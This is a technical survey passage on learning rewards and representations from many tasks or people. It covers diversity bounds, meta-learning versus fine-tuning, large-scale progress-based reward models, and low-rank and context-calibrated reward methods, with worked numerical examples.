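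Suppose the features have a complexity of 1,000 and each head 10. With perfect features, 1,000 examples of the new task bring the error down to 0.1. A learner without training tasks has to learn the features from the new task as well, and would need 101,000 examples for the same error. (The missing constants make these figures useful only for comparison.) How good the features are depends on the training data:

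| Training tasks | Examples per task | Diversity $\nu$ | Error from the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.41 |

Adding training tasks reduces the error only up to a point, because each new task has its own head to fit. With 1,000 examples per task and a diversity of 1, the error from the features never falls below 0.1, however many tasks there are. In the table, a few tasks with many examples do better than many tasks with few, whereas Yamada and colleagues found the opposite in their robot-arm experiment. The results probably differ because the table holds diversity fixed, while in practice adding tasks usually increases diversity.

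Training tasks are diverse in this sense if any features that work well for all of them would also work well for the new task. When each head is a weighted sum, $\nu$ is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of $\frac{1}{t}\sum_i w_i w_i^\top$, where $w_i$ are the weights of task $i$. This eigenvalue is the average squared weight on the combination of features the tasks use least. For Ana and Ben, whose weights on brevity and detail are (2, 1) and (1, 3), the eigenvalue is 0.95. If someone with weights (2, 1.2) replaces Ben, it falls to 0.008, and the error from the features becomes more than a hundred times as large. If both people have Ana's weights, it is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. Their answers then depend on a single mixture of brevity and detail, so training never requires the learner to represent the two separately.

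A developer can't calculate $\nu$ beforehand because it depends on the true weights. But the definition explains why training in a hundred kitchens with cold stoves does so little to prepare a robot for a kitchen with a hot one.

### What carries over to rewards

Preference queries fit this theory best. If each person's reward is a weighted sum of shared features, the Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression, a case that Tripuraneni and colleagues work out. In this setting, $d$ numbers describe the difference between two options, and $r$ hidden features, each a weighted sum of those numbers, determine everyone's preferences. Given enough training data, the error for a new person who answers $m$ questions shrinks as $\sqrt{r/m}$ instead of $\sqrt{d/m}$. With 1,000 numbers and 5 hidden features, the new person would need to answer about 1/200 as many questions for the same error.

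However, the theorem also requires each training person to answer a number of questions proportional to $d$. With $d=1{,}000$, each person would need to answer on the order of a thousand questions. PRISM's users gave far fewer answers, so the theorem offers no guarantee for such data, even though there are many users.

The theorem fits demonstrations less well than preference queries. It assumes that the inputs for all tasks come from the same distribution. A designer can arrange this for preference queries by drawing everyone's questions from the same pool, but people with different goals visit different states in their demonstrations. Someone who always heads for the door, for example, will rarely visit the states near the window. The theorem also assumes that examples are independent, whereas the steps of a demonstration depend on one another, so 50 steps towards a door may reveal only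 one choice. It also requires data sorted by task, and PEMIRL's demonstrations are unsorted. Finally, predicting choices with little error doesn't guarantee the right reward, because several rewards can explain the same demonstrations, and more data of the same kind may never distinguish them.

*Provable Representation Learning for Imitation Learning via Bi-level Optimization* (2020) derives bounds for imitation, where the heads output actions, assuming that all tasks come from one distribution. The sufficient number of training tasks is proportional to $H^4\log|\Phi|/\epsilon^2$, and the sufficient number of expert samples for a new task is proportional to $H^4K/\epsilon^2$. Here $H$ is the length of the task, $|\Phi|$ the number of possible feature functions, $K$ the number of actions and $\epsilon$ the tolerated error. If 1,000 yes-or-no settings determine the features and there are four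 actions, $\log|\Phi|$ is 693, so sharing features reduces the data for the new task by a factor of about 170. Doubling the task length multiplies both bounds by 16, because small copying errors lead the robot into unfamiliar states where it makes further errors.

This guarantee concerns the average new task. Chan, Pereida and Bergstra (2023), in *A Statistical Guarantee for Representation Transfer in Multitask Imitation Learning*, used diversity to obtain one for a particular new task:

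$$\text{loss of return}\;\leq\;\frac{2\sqrt{2}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{gen}}+2\zeta}$$

The prediction error $\varepsilon_{\text{gen}}$ falls with more data and rises when the training tasks are too similar, and $\zeta$ reflects how far the model is from being able to represent the expert's policy. The bound is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10, and the bound drops below 10 only if $\varepsilon_{\text{gen}}+2\zeta$ is under 0.00125. Part of $\varepsilon_{\text{gen}}$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of expert actions on the new task. If the constant of proportionality is 1, getting that part alone under 0.00125 takes more than 640,000 actions.

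Chan and colleagues first found how many demonstrations a policy learning from scratch needed to come close to the expert in each of four simulated environments. They then gave every training task eight times that number and varied the amount of data for the new task. Extra demonstrations of the new task improved the policy only marginally, while more training tasks and more data for each helped considerably. Pre-training outperformed learning from scratch in the two harder environments, a running cheetah and a walker, but made little difference in the two simple ones. One limitation they name is that there is no practical way to measure how diverse the training tasks are before training.

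*Multi-Task Imitation Learning for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for linear control, where sufficiently diverse demonstrations with shared features let a controller track its target more closely. All three analyses concern policies. A bound for rewards in IRL also has to account for planning, because raising the reward in one room can change the actions in every room on the way there. Barreto and colleagues' bound concerns rewards, but it holds for a fixed model, so it doesn't give the number of raters needed to learn good features.

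### Many contexts from a few factors

Diversity is harder to achieve when several things vary at once. Suppose a kitchen robot's penalty for moving fast depends on the heat of the stove, the fullness of the cup, the fragility of the dishes and the distance to the nearest child. If each factor has five levels, there are $5^4=625$ contexts, but only 20 factor levels. The number of values the robot has to learn depends on how the factors combine:

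| How the factors affect the penalty | Values to learn |
|---|---|
| Each factor adds its own amount | 17 |
| Each pair of factors can also have a joint effect | 113 |
| Every context can have its own penalty | 625 |

The first row has 17 values instead of 20 because the robot can learn one baseline penalty and, for each factor, four differences from it.

A robot that knows the factors' effects add up therefore needs only 17 well-chosen contexts. Random contexts would also cover the levels quickly, since each level appears about 20 times in 100 random training tasks. But roughly 85% of the 625 combinations never appear in those tasks, and if every context may have its own penalty, the robot can't learn the penalties for the missing combinations from them.

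Which row of the table applies is usually unknown. Suppose the penalty is 1 with a cold stove and an empty cup, 4 with a hot stove and an empty cup, and 2 with a cold stove and a full cup. With a hot stove and a full cup, the penalty is 5 if the effects add and 8 if they multiply. Demonstrations from the first three contexts cover every level of both factors but can't distinguish these two possibilities, so the learner also needs a demonstration with a hot stove and a full cup.

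Checking a few combinations is not conclusive either. If the additive rule correctly predicts the penalty in 20 randomly chosen contexts, the rule could still fail in up to about 14% of all contexts (87 of the 625), at the 95% confidence level.

SpriteWorld has the same structure on a larger scale. Its 100 sprites form 161,700 possible sets of three, so the 1,000 training tasks cover at most 0.6% of them. But each sprite appears in about 30 training tasks, and MandRIL did well on new combinations. Its network design made this easier. Judging by the layer sizes that Xu and colleagues list, the reward of each cell depends on a patch of about 30 by 30 pixels in an 80 by 80 image, so the network didn't have to learn from the data to ignore the rest of the image when scoring a sprite. The true rewards also had no joint effects, since the penalty for an obstacle is the same whatever the other two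 sprites are.

### Meta-learning or ordinary pre-training

The number of training tasks also matters in a dispute over whether meta-learning is worth using instead of a simpler method, which trains one model on all the tasks together and then fine-tunes it on the new one. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) found in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* that the simpler method did as well as meta-learning or better. In MandRIL's experiments, however, average-gradient pre-training did worse than no pre-training.

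Mandi and colleagues compared fine-tuning with three meta-learners: Reptile, PEARL, which infers a context code as PEMIRL does but for policies, and RL², which stores its experience in a recurrent network. They used three sets of tasks:

- In the video game Coinrun, they trained on up to 10,000 levels and tested on 20 new ones. Fine-tuning learned fastest and reached the highest score. Reptile also improved on the new levels, but RL² didn't.
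- In RLBench, a simulated robot arm trained on 10 tasks, such as picking up cups, and then faced an unseen one. Fine-tuning matched Reptile, and both did much better than PEARL.
- On Atari, the agents trained on up to 10 games and then had 100,000 steps to learn a new one. Results varied widely, and training from scratch was competitive with everything else.

The Atari result is weak support for fine-tuning, because there was little benefit from earlier games for any method to show. The settings also differ from MandRIL's in several ways:

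| | Fine-tuning experiments | MandRIL experiments |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner adapts | A policy | A reward |
| Information about the new task | Rewards from trial and error, sometimes with one or two demonstrations | Demonstrations only |
| Can one observation reveal the task? | Yes | No |
| Training tasks | 5 to 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| Meta-learning method | Reptile, PEARL and RL² | A version of MAML |

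The most important factor is probably whether a single observation reveals the task. Mandi and colleagues assume that an agent can always tell Pong from Breakout by looking at the screen, so one network can learn both games without conflict. In SpriteWorld, the same three sprites can appear in tasks with different goals. A reward trained on all of these tasks is a compromise between their goals, which the user's few demonstrations must then undo. Xu and colleagues also pre-trained on a single SpriteWorld task, which did about as well as starting from random parameters. The harm therefore seems to come from averaging conflicting tasks rather than from pre-training itself.

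The same difference may explain PEARL's failure on RLBench. Mandi and colleagues suspect that its encoder never learned to produce useful codes because the images already showed which training task the robot faced. They argue that earlier results favoured meta-learning because the experiments tested variations of one task, such as running forwards and backwards, where the learner has to work out what is different.

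Comparisons in reward learning partly fit this account. Meta-learning helped with hidden contexts, such as driving styles and individual users, in experiments by Wang, Li and Chan and by Cai and colleagues. Lin and colleagues found that joint training sometimes beat MAML when the context was a language, which is visible in the text. But Mandi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which pre-training matched meta-reinforcement learning on variations of a single task. In reinforcement learning, the learner can correct a bad starting point over many rewarded attempts, so the starting point may matter less than it does with five demonstrations.

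A fair test would give both methods the same demonstrations, computing time and hidden contexts, but neither side ran one. Mandi and colleagues tried only one gradient-based meta-learner, Reptile, with three inner steps in Coinrun. In the earlier example with one parameter, Reptile with three steps would settle at 0.67, closer to the 0.8 of joint training than to MAML's 0.2. Xu and colleagues pre-trained the baseline for the houses for 150,000 steps, while their settings allow up to 15 million training steps. If both figures count the same kind of step, the baseline may have had much less training than MandRIL.

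### The case for a million trajectories

If broad training data matter more than how a method uses them, one could collect as much data as possible and train a single reward model for all tasks. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues took this approach in *Robometer* (2026). They object that most IRL methods require new expert demonstrations whenever the task changes. Their model takes a video and a written instruction, such as "move the banana", and estimates how much of the task the robot has completed, so the user only has to write a sentence to specify a new task.

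Liang and colleagues' training set has more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people and simulated robots. If each trajectory took a minute to record, the whole set would take about 16,700 hours. They assembled it largely from existing datasets, so other researchers had already done most of that work.

The model learns from successful trajectories by estimating progress. A frame halfway through the video has a target of 0.5, and the last frame has a target of 1. These targets don't work for failures, such as when a robot carries a cup most of the way and drops it. Liang and colleagues handled failures with comparisons that need no new human labels. The model learns to prefer a success to a failure at the same task, a video that matches the instruction to one that doesn't, and a normal video to one in which part of the action runs backwards.

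The model was tested on 976 new trajectories from three institutions, where it had to rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. The score, Kendall's tau, is 1 if every pair of attempts is in the right order and 0 if as many pairs are wrong as right.

| Version, trained on the large dataset | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons, without failures | 0.54 |
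| Progress and comparisons, with failures | 0.64 |
| The same training without a pre-trained vision-language model | 0.01 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.31 means that about 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%.

More trajectories helped. Liang and colleagues' model scored 0.55 when trained on the smaller dataset used for RoboReward, an earlier reward model that scored 0.50, and 0.64 when trained on the full dataset. The type of data seemed to matter too. In a separate test within one simulator, training on 1,709 successful demonstrations gave a tau of 0.74 on unseen tasks, and adding 1,929 failures raised it to 0.92. A few thousand trajectories were therefore enough when the new tasks used the same simulator.

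*Robometer*, in the last row of the table, relied on more data than the million trajectories, because it started from a model already trained on a huge collection of images and text. A network with 500 million parameters but without this pretraining could barely rank the attempts, despite training on the same robot data.

After at most 45 minutes of practice with the resulting rewards, a real robot arm's success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% when it used RoboReward's scores. Each rate comes from 20 attempts. RoboReward often gave the maximum score for picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

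Fine-tuning also raised the model's tau from 0.44 to about 0.80 on a dataset of 11,000 robot successes, failures and corrections. The underlying vision-language model reached only 0.10 with the same fine-tuning. This is strong evidence that broad pre-training helps in a setting where the task is given in the instruction.

For personal preferences and changing contexts, the evidence is much weaker. A robot that carries a cup straight over a hot stove and one that goes around it both complete the instruction, so both videos end with a progress of 1. Attempts at the same task are compared only when their outcomes differ, so the model never learns which of the two successful routes a person would prefer. A million more trajectories labelled in the same way would not teach it that, unless the instructions mentioned the stove.

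## Assuming that tasks are mixtures of a few patterns

A learner that can't get more data from each person can instead assume more about how people's tasks are related. Under the low-rank assumption, many tasks are weighted mixtures of a few shared patterns. The name comes from linear algebra, where the rank of a table of numbers is the smallest number of patterns that can be mixed to produce every row. Here, each row is a task.

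Tran and colleagues apply this assumption to recordings of many people acting in the same environment. In their example, a train line closes and a planner wants to predict how each commuter will re-route. Commuters weigh speed, cost and crowding differently. Each has used only a few stations, but other commuters have used the rest.

### Fitting everyone's choices at once

The method starts with people's choices, not their rewards. Each action in each state has a score, and the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its score. For task $i$, the score of action $a$ in state $s$ is

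$$\Theta_i(s,a)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} W_{ij}\,\phi_j(s,a)$$

Each pattern $\phi_j$ lists a score for every action in every state, and $W_{ij}$ is the weight of that pattern in task $i$. Adding the same amount to all the scores in a state doesn't change the action probabilities, so the method fixes one action's score at zero. It then searches for the weights and patterns that make the recorded actions most probable, with a penalty on large values that favours few patterns.

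Suppose there are 128 tasks, 100 states and 4 actions. Each state has three free scores, so fitting the tasks separately means estimating $128\times100\times3=38{,}400$ numbers. With four patterns, the learner estimates 1,200 numbers for the patterns and 512 for the weights, or 1,712 in total. A new task adds four weights instead of 300 scores.

The assumption that choices are mixtures of a few patterns is an approximation. Even if everyone's reward is an exact mixture of four features, describing their choices may take more than four patterns, because planning is not linear. Tran and colleagues still prefer this assumption to one about rewards, because they can check it against recorded behaviour, whereas rewards are hidden.

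### Turning patterns into rewards

Suppose a person at a gate can go on to a tap or turn back. At the tap, the person can drink or turn back. Drinking ends the task, and so does turning back at either place. The person goes on from the gate 82% of the time and, once at the tap, drinks 98% of the time. If turning back has a score of zero, going on from the gate has a score of 1.5 and drinking has a score of 4.

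Many rewards would explain these choices, so the method normalises them, here by requiring the rewards of the two actions in each place to average zero. The rewards at the tap are then 2 for drinking and −2 for turning back. In the maximum-entropy model, being at the tap is worth $\log(e^2+e^{-2})=2.02$. With a discount factor of 0.9, this adds 1.82 to the score for going through the gate. That score is only 1.5, so the reward for going through must be 0.32 lower than the reward for turning back.

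The method does this calculation for all states by regression on the recorded next states, so it can recover rewards without a model of the original environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) had proposed the same procedure for a single task under the name GenPQR. One model learns to predict the person's actions, and regressions then estimate the consequences of those actions.

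When the normalised average is zero, the conversion is linear, so the reward of a mixture is the same mixture of the patterns' rewards. For 128 tasks with four patterns, the learner could therefore convert only the four patterns and recombine the results. But the exact conversion applies to the logarithms of the action probabilities, which equal the scores minus a correction, $\log\sum_b \exp\Theta_i(s,b)$, and the correction for a mixture is generally not the same mixture of the patterns' corrections. If a person's weights double, for example, the score at the gate doubles from 1.5 to 3, but the correction rises only from 1.70 to 3.05. The learner may therefore have to run an exact conversion separately for every task.

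In all their main experiments, Tran and colleagues leave out the correction and convert the patterns directly. Their theorem covers only the exact conversion, not this shortcut. In the gate example, the shortcut would make the reward for going through 3.3 higher than for turning back, instead of 0.32 lower. A policy trained on the shortcut's rewards would go through more than 99% of the time, although the person does so only 82% of the time. If the learner fixed the score for going on at zero instead, the shortcut would make the reward for going through 0.30 lower, which is almost right. The choice of which action's score to fix doesn't affect the predicted behaviour, but here it greatly changes the reward.

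Errors of this size don't seem to have been a problem in the experiments. Tran and colleagues compared the two conversions 12 times. Each was better in five comparisons, and there was no clear difference in the other two. The exact conversion took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long as the other with five or eight tasks, and its running time grew with the number of tasks.

### Learning about states a person never visited

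Suppose two patterns describe all commuters, and the learner has worked out from other stations that three commuters have weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). At a station the third commuter has never used, the first commuter's score for taking the express instead of the slow train is 2, and the second's is −1. These are the values of the two patterns at that station, so the third commuter's score is their sum, 1, and the learner predicts that this person would take the express 73% of the time.

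If the only visitors had been a hundred commuters with weights (1, 0), the learner would have no data on the second pattern there and could not infer the third commuter's score. The people who visit a state must therefore have weights that together span all the patterns. Each person must also visit enough different states for the learner to work out their weights.

Tran and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

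$$c_0=\min_{\Delta}\;\frac{\sum_{i,s} d_{i,s}\,\lVert\Delta_i(s)\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,s}\lVert\Delta_i(s)\rVert^2}$$

Here $d_{i,s}$ is the share of the data that comes from task $i$ in state $s$, and $\Delta$ ranges over the errors that the low-rank fit could make. If $c_0$ is above zero, every such error changes the predictions somewhere in the data. In their smallest example, with two tasks and two states, the second task has no data in the second state, yet $c_0$ is at least 1/76. As with Tripuraneni and colleagues' measure of diversity, a developer can't calculate the coefficient beforehand.

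They tested the idea by deleting data. In selected states, they removed more and more observations from the tasks that contributed most to one combination of patterns. In control states, they removed the same number of observations without targeting those tasks. The error in the targeted combination grew with the number of deletions, and the extra error relative to the control states was concentrated in that combination. This is good evidence that the variety of tasks that visit a state matters separately from the number of visits.

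### What the error bound guarantees

Leaving out constants and a smaller term, the theorem states that the combined error in all the tasks' scores is at most about

$$\frac{1}{c_0}\sqrt{\frac{k\,q\,\log\big(2(N+SA)/\delta\big)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. There are $N$ tasks, $S$ states, $A$ actions and $n$ recorded choices across all tasks, and $q$ is roughly the largest share of the data from any one task or state. Four times as many choices halve the bound, while four times as many patterns double it. The loss of reward in a new environment is at most this error multiplied by two further factors. One is $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the new environment's discount factor, and the other depends on how the reward conversion and the states visited there amplify the error.

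Adding people can lower the bound on the average error without improving the guarantee for any one person. Suppose everyone visits every state equally often and supplies a fixed number of choices. Then $c_0=1/(NS)$, which falls as people join. With 100 states and 4 actions, the bound on the combined error stays about the same up to 150 people, apart from the logarithm, so the bound on the average squared error per person falls. For any one person, though, the theorem only guarantees that their error is no larger than the combined error.

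The bound's constants are also very large. In the two-task example, if all scores lie between −1 and 1, the bound rules out nothing further until there are hundreds of billions of choices. The predicted rates are more believable. In a simulation with a baseline of about four million choices, the error changed with the amount of data and the number of states roughly as predicted, but grew more slowly than predicted with the number of actions and patterns. For this test, Tran and colleagues used a penalty 32 times smaller than the theorem's.

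### Three simulated environments

The experiments used three environments. In FourRooms, an agent that sees only nearby cells collects coloured objects, and tasks differ in which colours earn a reward. In Highway, drivers put different weights on speed, collisions, distance to the car in front and lane changes. In RecSim, simulated users choose between recommended items on four topics and lose interest in a topic after five to eight clicks.

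The table gives the correlation between inferred and true rewards for 128 tasks, measured only in states that appear in other tasks' data but not in the task's own. IQ-Learn first learns the long-term value of actions, then derives the reward from it.

| Method and choices per task | FourRooms | Highway | RecSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank, 100 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Separate GenPQR, 100 | 0.28 | −0.10 | 0.13 |
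| Separate IQ-Learn, 100 | 0.06 | −0.07 | 0.10 |
| Clustering into four groups, 100 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Low-rank, 500 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Separate GenPQR, 500 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Separate IQ-Learn, 500 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Clustering into four groups, 500 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

The low-rank method had a large lead in RecSim and a clear one in FourRooms, though a correlation of 0.53 explains only 28% of the variation in the true reward. Clustering did just as well on Highway with 500 choices per task, but it needed many tasks to do well. With 100 choices per task, its correlation on Highway rose from 0.30 with 8 tasks to 0.82 with 128, probably because each group had more data.

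Tran and colleagues tried different numbers of groups for clustering on the original sets of five or eight tasks, with 10,000 choices each, and four was not always best. Clustering's best results were 0.53 in FourRooms, 0.77 in Highway and 0.34 in RecSim, compared with 0.72, 0.84 and 0.72 for the low-rank method. With the same amount of data, fitting each task separately came close to the low-rank method only in Highway, where each driver's own data eventually covered most situations. A RecSim user who keeps choosing the same topics provides little information about other topics, however long the recording is.

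Adding tasks to the joint fit hardly changed the low-rank results. In RecSim with 500 choices per task, the correlation was 0.78 with both 8 and 128 tasks. The first eight tasks already spanned all four reward features, so further tasks added little. More tasks did help people who joined later. When Tran and colleagues froze the patterns and fitted only the weights of new tasks, patterns learned from 128 tasks gave correlations about 0.15 higher than patterns learned from eight.

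These tests suit the method because every true reward was a weighted sum of four hidden features and the method used four patterns. When Tran and colleagues varied the number of patterns, accuracy stopped improving at four in RecSim but kept rising in the other two environments, because the choices there required more patterns than the rewards did. Too few patterns reduced accuracy gradually, and extra ones did little harm.

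### New conditions, running time and missing comparisons

Tran and colleagues tested transfer to changed conditions only in RecSim. They recommended each user's favourite topic less often, so users spent more time on topics they had rarely chosen before. The low-rank rewards gave the highest return, as a share of the best possible return, at every level of change. For each extra 10% of time users spent in states missing from their own data, the returns of IQ-Learn and separate GenPQR fell by about 17 percentage points, while the low-rank method's return showed no clear change (a rise of 2.6 points, 95% confidence interval −3.2 to 8.3).

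The transfer test used RecSim because it has few enough states that the best policy can be calculated exactly. Plausible changes to the other two environments didn't push agents far enough into unfamiliar states for a clean test. The evidence for transfer therefore comes from one small simulated recommender, and the method had to be given the rules of the changed environment.

The low-rank method's running time grew roughly as $N^{0.21}$, where $N$ is the number of tasks, so it took about 1.8 times as long with 128 tasks as with 8. The same increase made separate fitting take about 16 times as long. With 128 tasks, the low-rank method was about 13 times as fast as separate GenPQR on Highway, 6 times as fast in FourRooms and 4 times as fast in RecSim. IQ-Learn was faster when there were few tasks.

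Tran and colleagues work only with recordings, so they didn't test PEMIRL or MH-AIRL, which both need a simulator during training. It is therefore unknown which approach would do better where a simulator is available. They also didn't test their method on real people's behaviour. The theorem covers finite state spaces with known dynamics, but Highway has continuous states and the experiments estimated the patterns with neural networks.

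The reported correlations also don't test the shared normalisation, because Tran and colleagues normalised the true rewards in the same way before comparing them with the learned ones. In the gate example, suppose the true rewards at the tap are 4 for drinking and 0 for turning back, instead of 2 and −2. The same choices then imply that the reward for going through the gate is 2.12 lower than the reward for turning back. If someone removes the tap, so that going through ends the task, the person will go through 11% of the time, but the normalised reward predicts 42%.

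### When the learner can see the rewards

Guo and Moothedath (2026), in *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the rewards themselves have a low-rank structure. They study ordinary reinforcement learning, so the learner receives the reward for each action. It also knows the features and can explore. The learner first explores the shared environment without rewards, then designs a policy to collect informative data, estimates all the tasks' rewards together, and plans for each task.

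They proved that this recovers the rewards to within a chosen error if the number of observations per task satisfies

$$\frac{K}{C}\;\geq\;(d+T)\,r\left(\frac{d}{\zeta^2\,\delta_0\,\sigma_{\min}}\right)^{2}$$

There are $r$ patterns, $T$ tasks and $d$ features. $\delta_0$ is the tolerated error in the patterns, at most 0.1. $\sigma_{\min}$ measures the strength of the weakest pattern, $\zeta$ measures how well exploration covers the features, and $C$ is a constant above 1. The first simulation has 100 tasks, 100 features and two patterns. Even with the most favourable values of $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\zeta$, the condition requires at least 80,000 observations per task. But the observed rewards contain no noise, so 100 suitable observations of a single task would determine its 100 weights exactly. The theorem therefore shows that the shared patterns can be recovered, but not that sharing them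 reduces the amount of data needed.

In that simulation, the method lost less reward than a standard algorithm that learned each task separately. How the method explored mattered a great deal. Guo and Moothedath gave half of the actions in each state the same uninformative features, and estimates based on random actions were poor. Tran and colleagues' method can't send anyone to a poorly covered state, so it depends on people's habits differing enough.

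The second simulation, a 5 × 5 maze with five goals, also gave accurate estimates, but it fits the theory less well. The reward was based on the distance to the goal. If the reward was exactly that distance, the five rewards need five patterns, but the theorem allows at most half as many patterns as tasks.

### One person's reward over time

The rows of the table can represent moments in one person's life rather than different people. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) describes an agent moving around a 5 × 5 grid that contains a home and a source of water. At each of 50 time steps, the agent's reward is a different mixture of the same two patterns, one for being at home and one for being at the water. With five actions per cell, specifying the reward separately for each step would take 6,250 numbers, while the two patterns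 and their weights take 350.

Shehab and colleagues consider all the rewards that explain the agent's behaviour, without fixing the average reward in each state, and look for the one with the fewest patterns. The low-rank assumption therefore also helps them choose among rewards that fit equally well. Minimising the number of patterns directly is hard, so they minimise the nuclear norm, a measure of the table's size that tends to favour low rank. This gives a simple explanation of the behaviour, but not necessarily the true one.

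To test transfer, they inferred the reward in an open grid and planned with it in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with sticky cells that the agent often failed to leave. The table shows how well each policy predicted the behaviour of an agent with the true reward, measured by log-likelihood (higher is better).

| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Planned with the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
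| Planned with the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Planned with an earlier method's changing reward | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Planned with one fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Old policy from the open grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The low-rank reward came close to the true one in both grids. With barriers, the other two inferred rewards did worse than keeping the old policy. However, every method started from the agent's exact action probabilities, which no finite set of demonstrations could provide.

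A related experiment suggests how much data this may take. It assumed that the reward stays constant apart from a few sudden switches. With 200,000 trajectories, the algorithm found an average of 1.1 of the five switches, and it needed 8 million to find all five in every run. No person could repeat a 50-step task that many times. These figures are for the switching assumption, not the low-rank one, but both methods have to estimate action probabilities separately for every cell and time step.

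*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) tested another model of changing rewards on real behaviour. Ten thirsty mice explored a labyrinth with 127 locations for seven hours in the dark and could collect water at most once every 90 seconds. The model divided their movements into phases with different rewards, including one for exploring. Its log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for an earlier switching method. There was no true reward to compare with, so this score measures how well the model predicted the mice's moves.

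## Separating what a person wants from what the context makes important

The low-rank methods estimate a few shared patterns from behaviour, without tying them to particular features or contexts. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues instead assume that a person's priorities stay the same everywhere and that the context changes only each feature's saliency, or how much it matters. If this is right, a learner can work out how a stove's heat affects saliency once and reuse the result in every task.

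### Counting the weights

Suppose 20 people use a robot in 10 contexts, and three features describe what the robot does. If each person can weigh each feature differently in each context, the learner has to find 3 × 10 × 20 = 600 weights. Now suppose that the weight of person $p$ on feature $i$ in context $c$ is a product:

$$w_{p,i,c}=\theta_{p,i}\;s_{i,c}$$

The personal weight $\theta_{p,i}$ doesn't depend on the context, and the saliency $s_{i,c}$ is the same for everyone. The learner has to find only 90 numbers: 60 personal weights and 30 saliencies. A new person adds three numbers instead of 30, and the learner can predict that person's weights even in contexts where it has never observed that person.

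This is a low-rank assumption with a single pattern per feature. A table of the weights on stove distance would have a row for each person and a column for each context, and every row would have to be a multiple of one shared row. If one cook's weight is 6 on high heat and another's is 2, the first cook's weight must also be three times the second's on low heat. A researcher could check this by observing both cooks at several temperatures.

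People's choices reveal only the product of personal weight and saliency. A product of 6 could come from a personal weight of 6 and a saliency of 1, or from a personal weight of 12 and a saliency of 0.5. The learner therefore has to fix a scale, for example by setting each feature's largest saliency to 1, which leaves 87 free parameters.

The saving disappears if each person also has their own saliencies. There are then 600 saliencies and 60 personal weights, and fixing a scale for each person and feature brings the total back to 600. But the 20 rows could also be 20 tasks that one person gives the robot, such as a hurried breakfast and a dinner with guests. The learner then needs 90 numbers for that person, provided heat affects the stove's importance in the same way in every task.

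### Reshaping a feature

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues allow context to do more than multiply a feature. They start from base features that a designer has written down, such as the distance between the robot's hand and the stove. For each base feature $\phi_i$, a small neural network takes the feature's value together with the state and outputs a calibrated feature, $\phi'_i$. The reward is a weighted sum of the calibrated features:

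$$R(s)=\sum_i \theta_i\,\phi'_i\big(\phi_i(s),s\big)$$

The weights $\theta_i$ represent the person's priorities and stay the same when the context changes. To fix the scale, the method rescales each network's output to run from 0 to 1.

The true stove feature in their simulations shows what such a network has to learn. With the distance $d$ and the heat $h$ both between 0 and 1, its value is 1 when the stove is off, and otherwise

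$$\min\Big(\max\big((d+1)^2+2(h-1)^2-3,\;0\big),\;1\Big)$$

A value of 1 means that the robot fully respects the stove, and 0 means that it doesn't respect it at all.

| Heat of the stove | Value stays at 0 up to a distance of | Value reaches 1 at a distance of |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Never 0 | Any distance |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1 |

Multiplying distance by a saliency can't reproduce this table, because heat also changes the range in which distance matters. When the stove is on full heat, distances of 0.2 and 0.5 are equally bad, but when it is barely warm, 0.5 is as good as any greater distance.

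A saliency of zero would give a cold stove a value of 0 at every distance, whereas the calibrated feature gives it 1. Both make distance irrelevant while the stove is off, since a constant doesn't change which position is best. But they differ when comparing a cold kitchen with a hot one. Under the calibrated feature, hovering right over a cold stove is as good as staying as far as possible from a hot one.

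### Questions about one feature

The answer to an ordinary preference query combines a person's priorities with saliency, which is how much the context makes each feature matter. Suppose a robot can hold a cup level but close to a warm stove, or tilt the cup but stay further away, and a person prefers the first. The answer shows that keeping the cup level mattered more to this person than distance from the stove at this temperature, but not whether the person cares little about stoves in general or considers this one too cool to matter.

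Forsey-Smerek and colleagues therefore introduced the contextual feature query, in which a person chooses the state where the robot better respects one named feature, given the context. The two states can differ in context, so the person might compare a hand near a lukewarm stove with a hand slightly further from a glowing one. Under the model, the answer depends only on how heat and distance combine, so someone who cares mostly about spills could give the same answer as someone who cares mostly about burns.

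People can also answer that the two states are equal, which moves the two calibrated values closer together. These answers are especially useful for learning that a feature doesn't matter in some context, such as distance from the stove when the stove is off. Training weights errors on these answers ten times as heavily as errors on other answers.

Learning has two stages. In the first, the learner uses contextual feature queries to train a separate network for each calibrated feature, using the Bradley-Terry model with calibrated values in place of rewards. In the second, it freezes these networks and fits the weights $\theta_i$ to ordinary preference queries. If the answer to a preference query is "equal", the learner skips it and asks a new question, because this worked better. A new task needs only the second stage, which fits one weight per feature.

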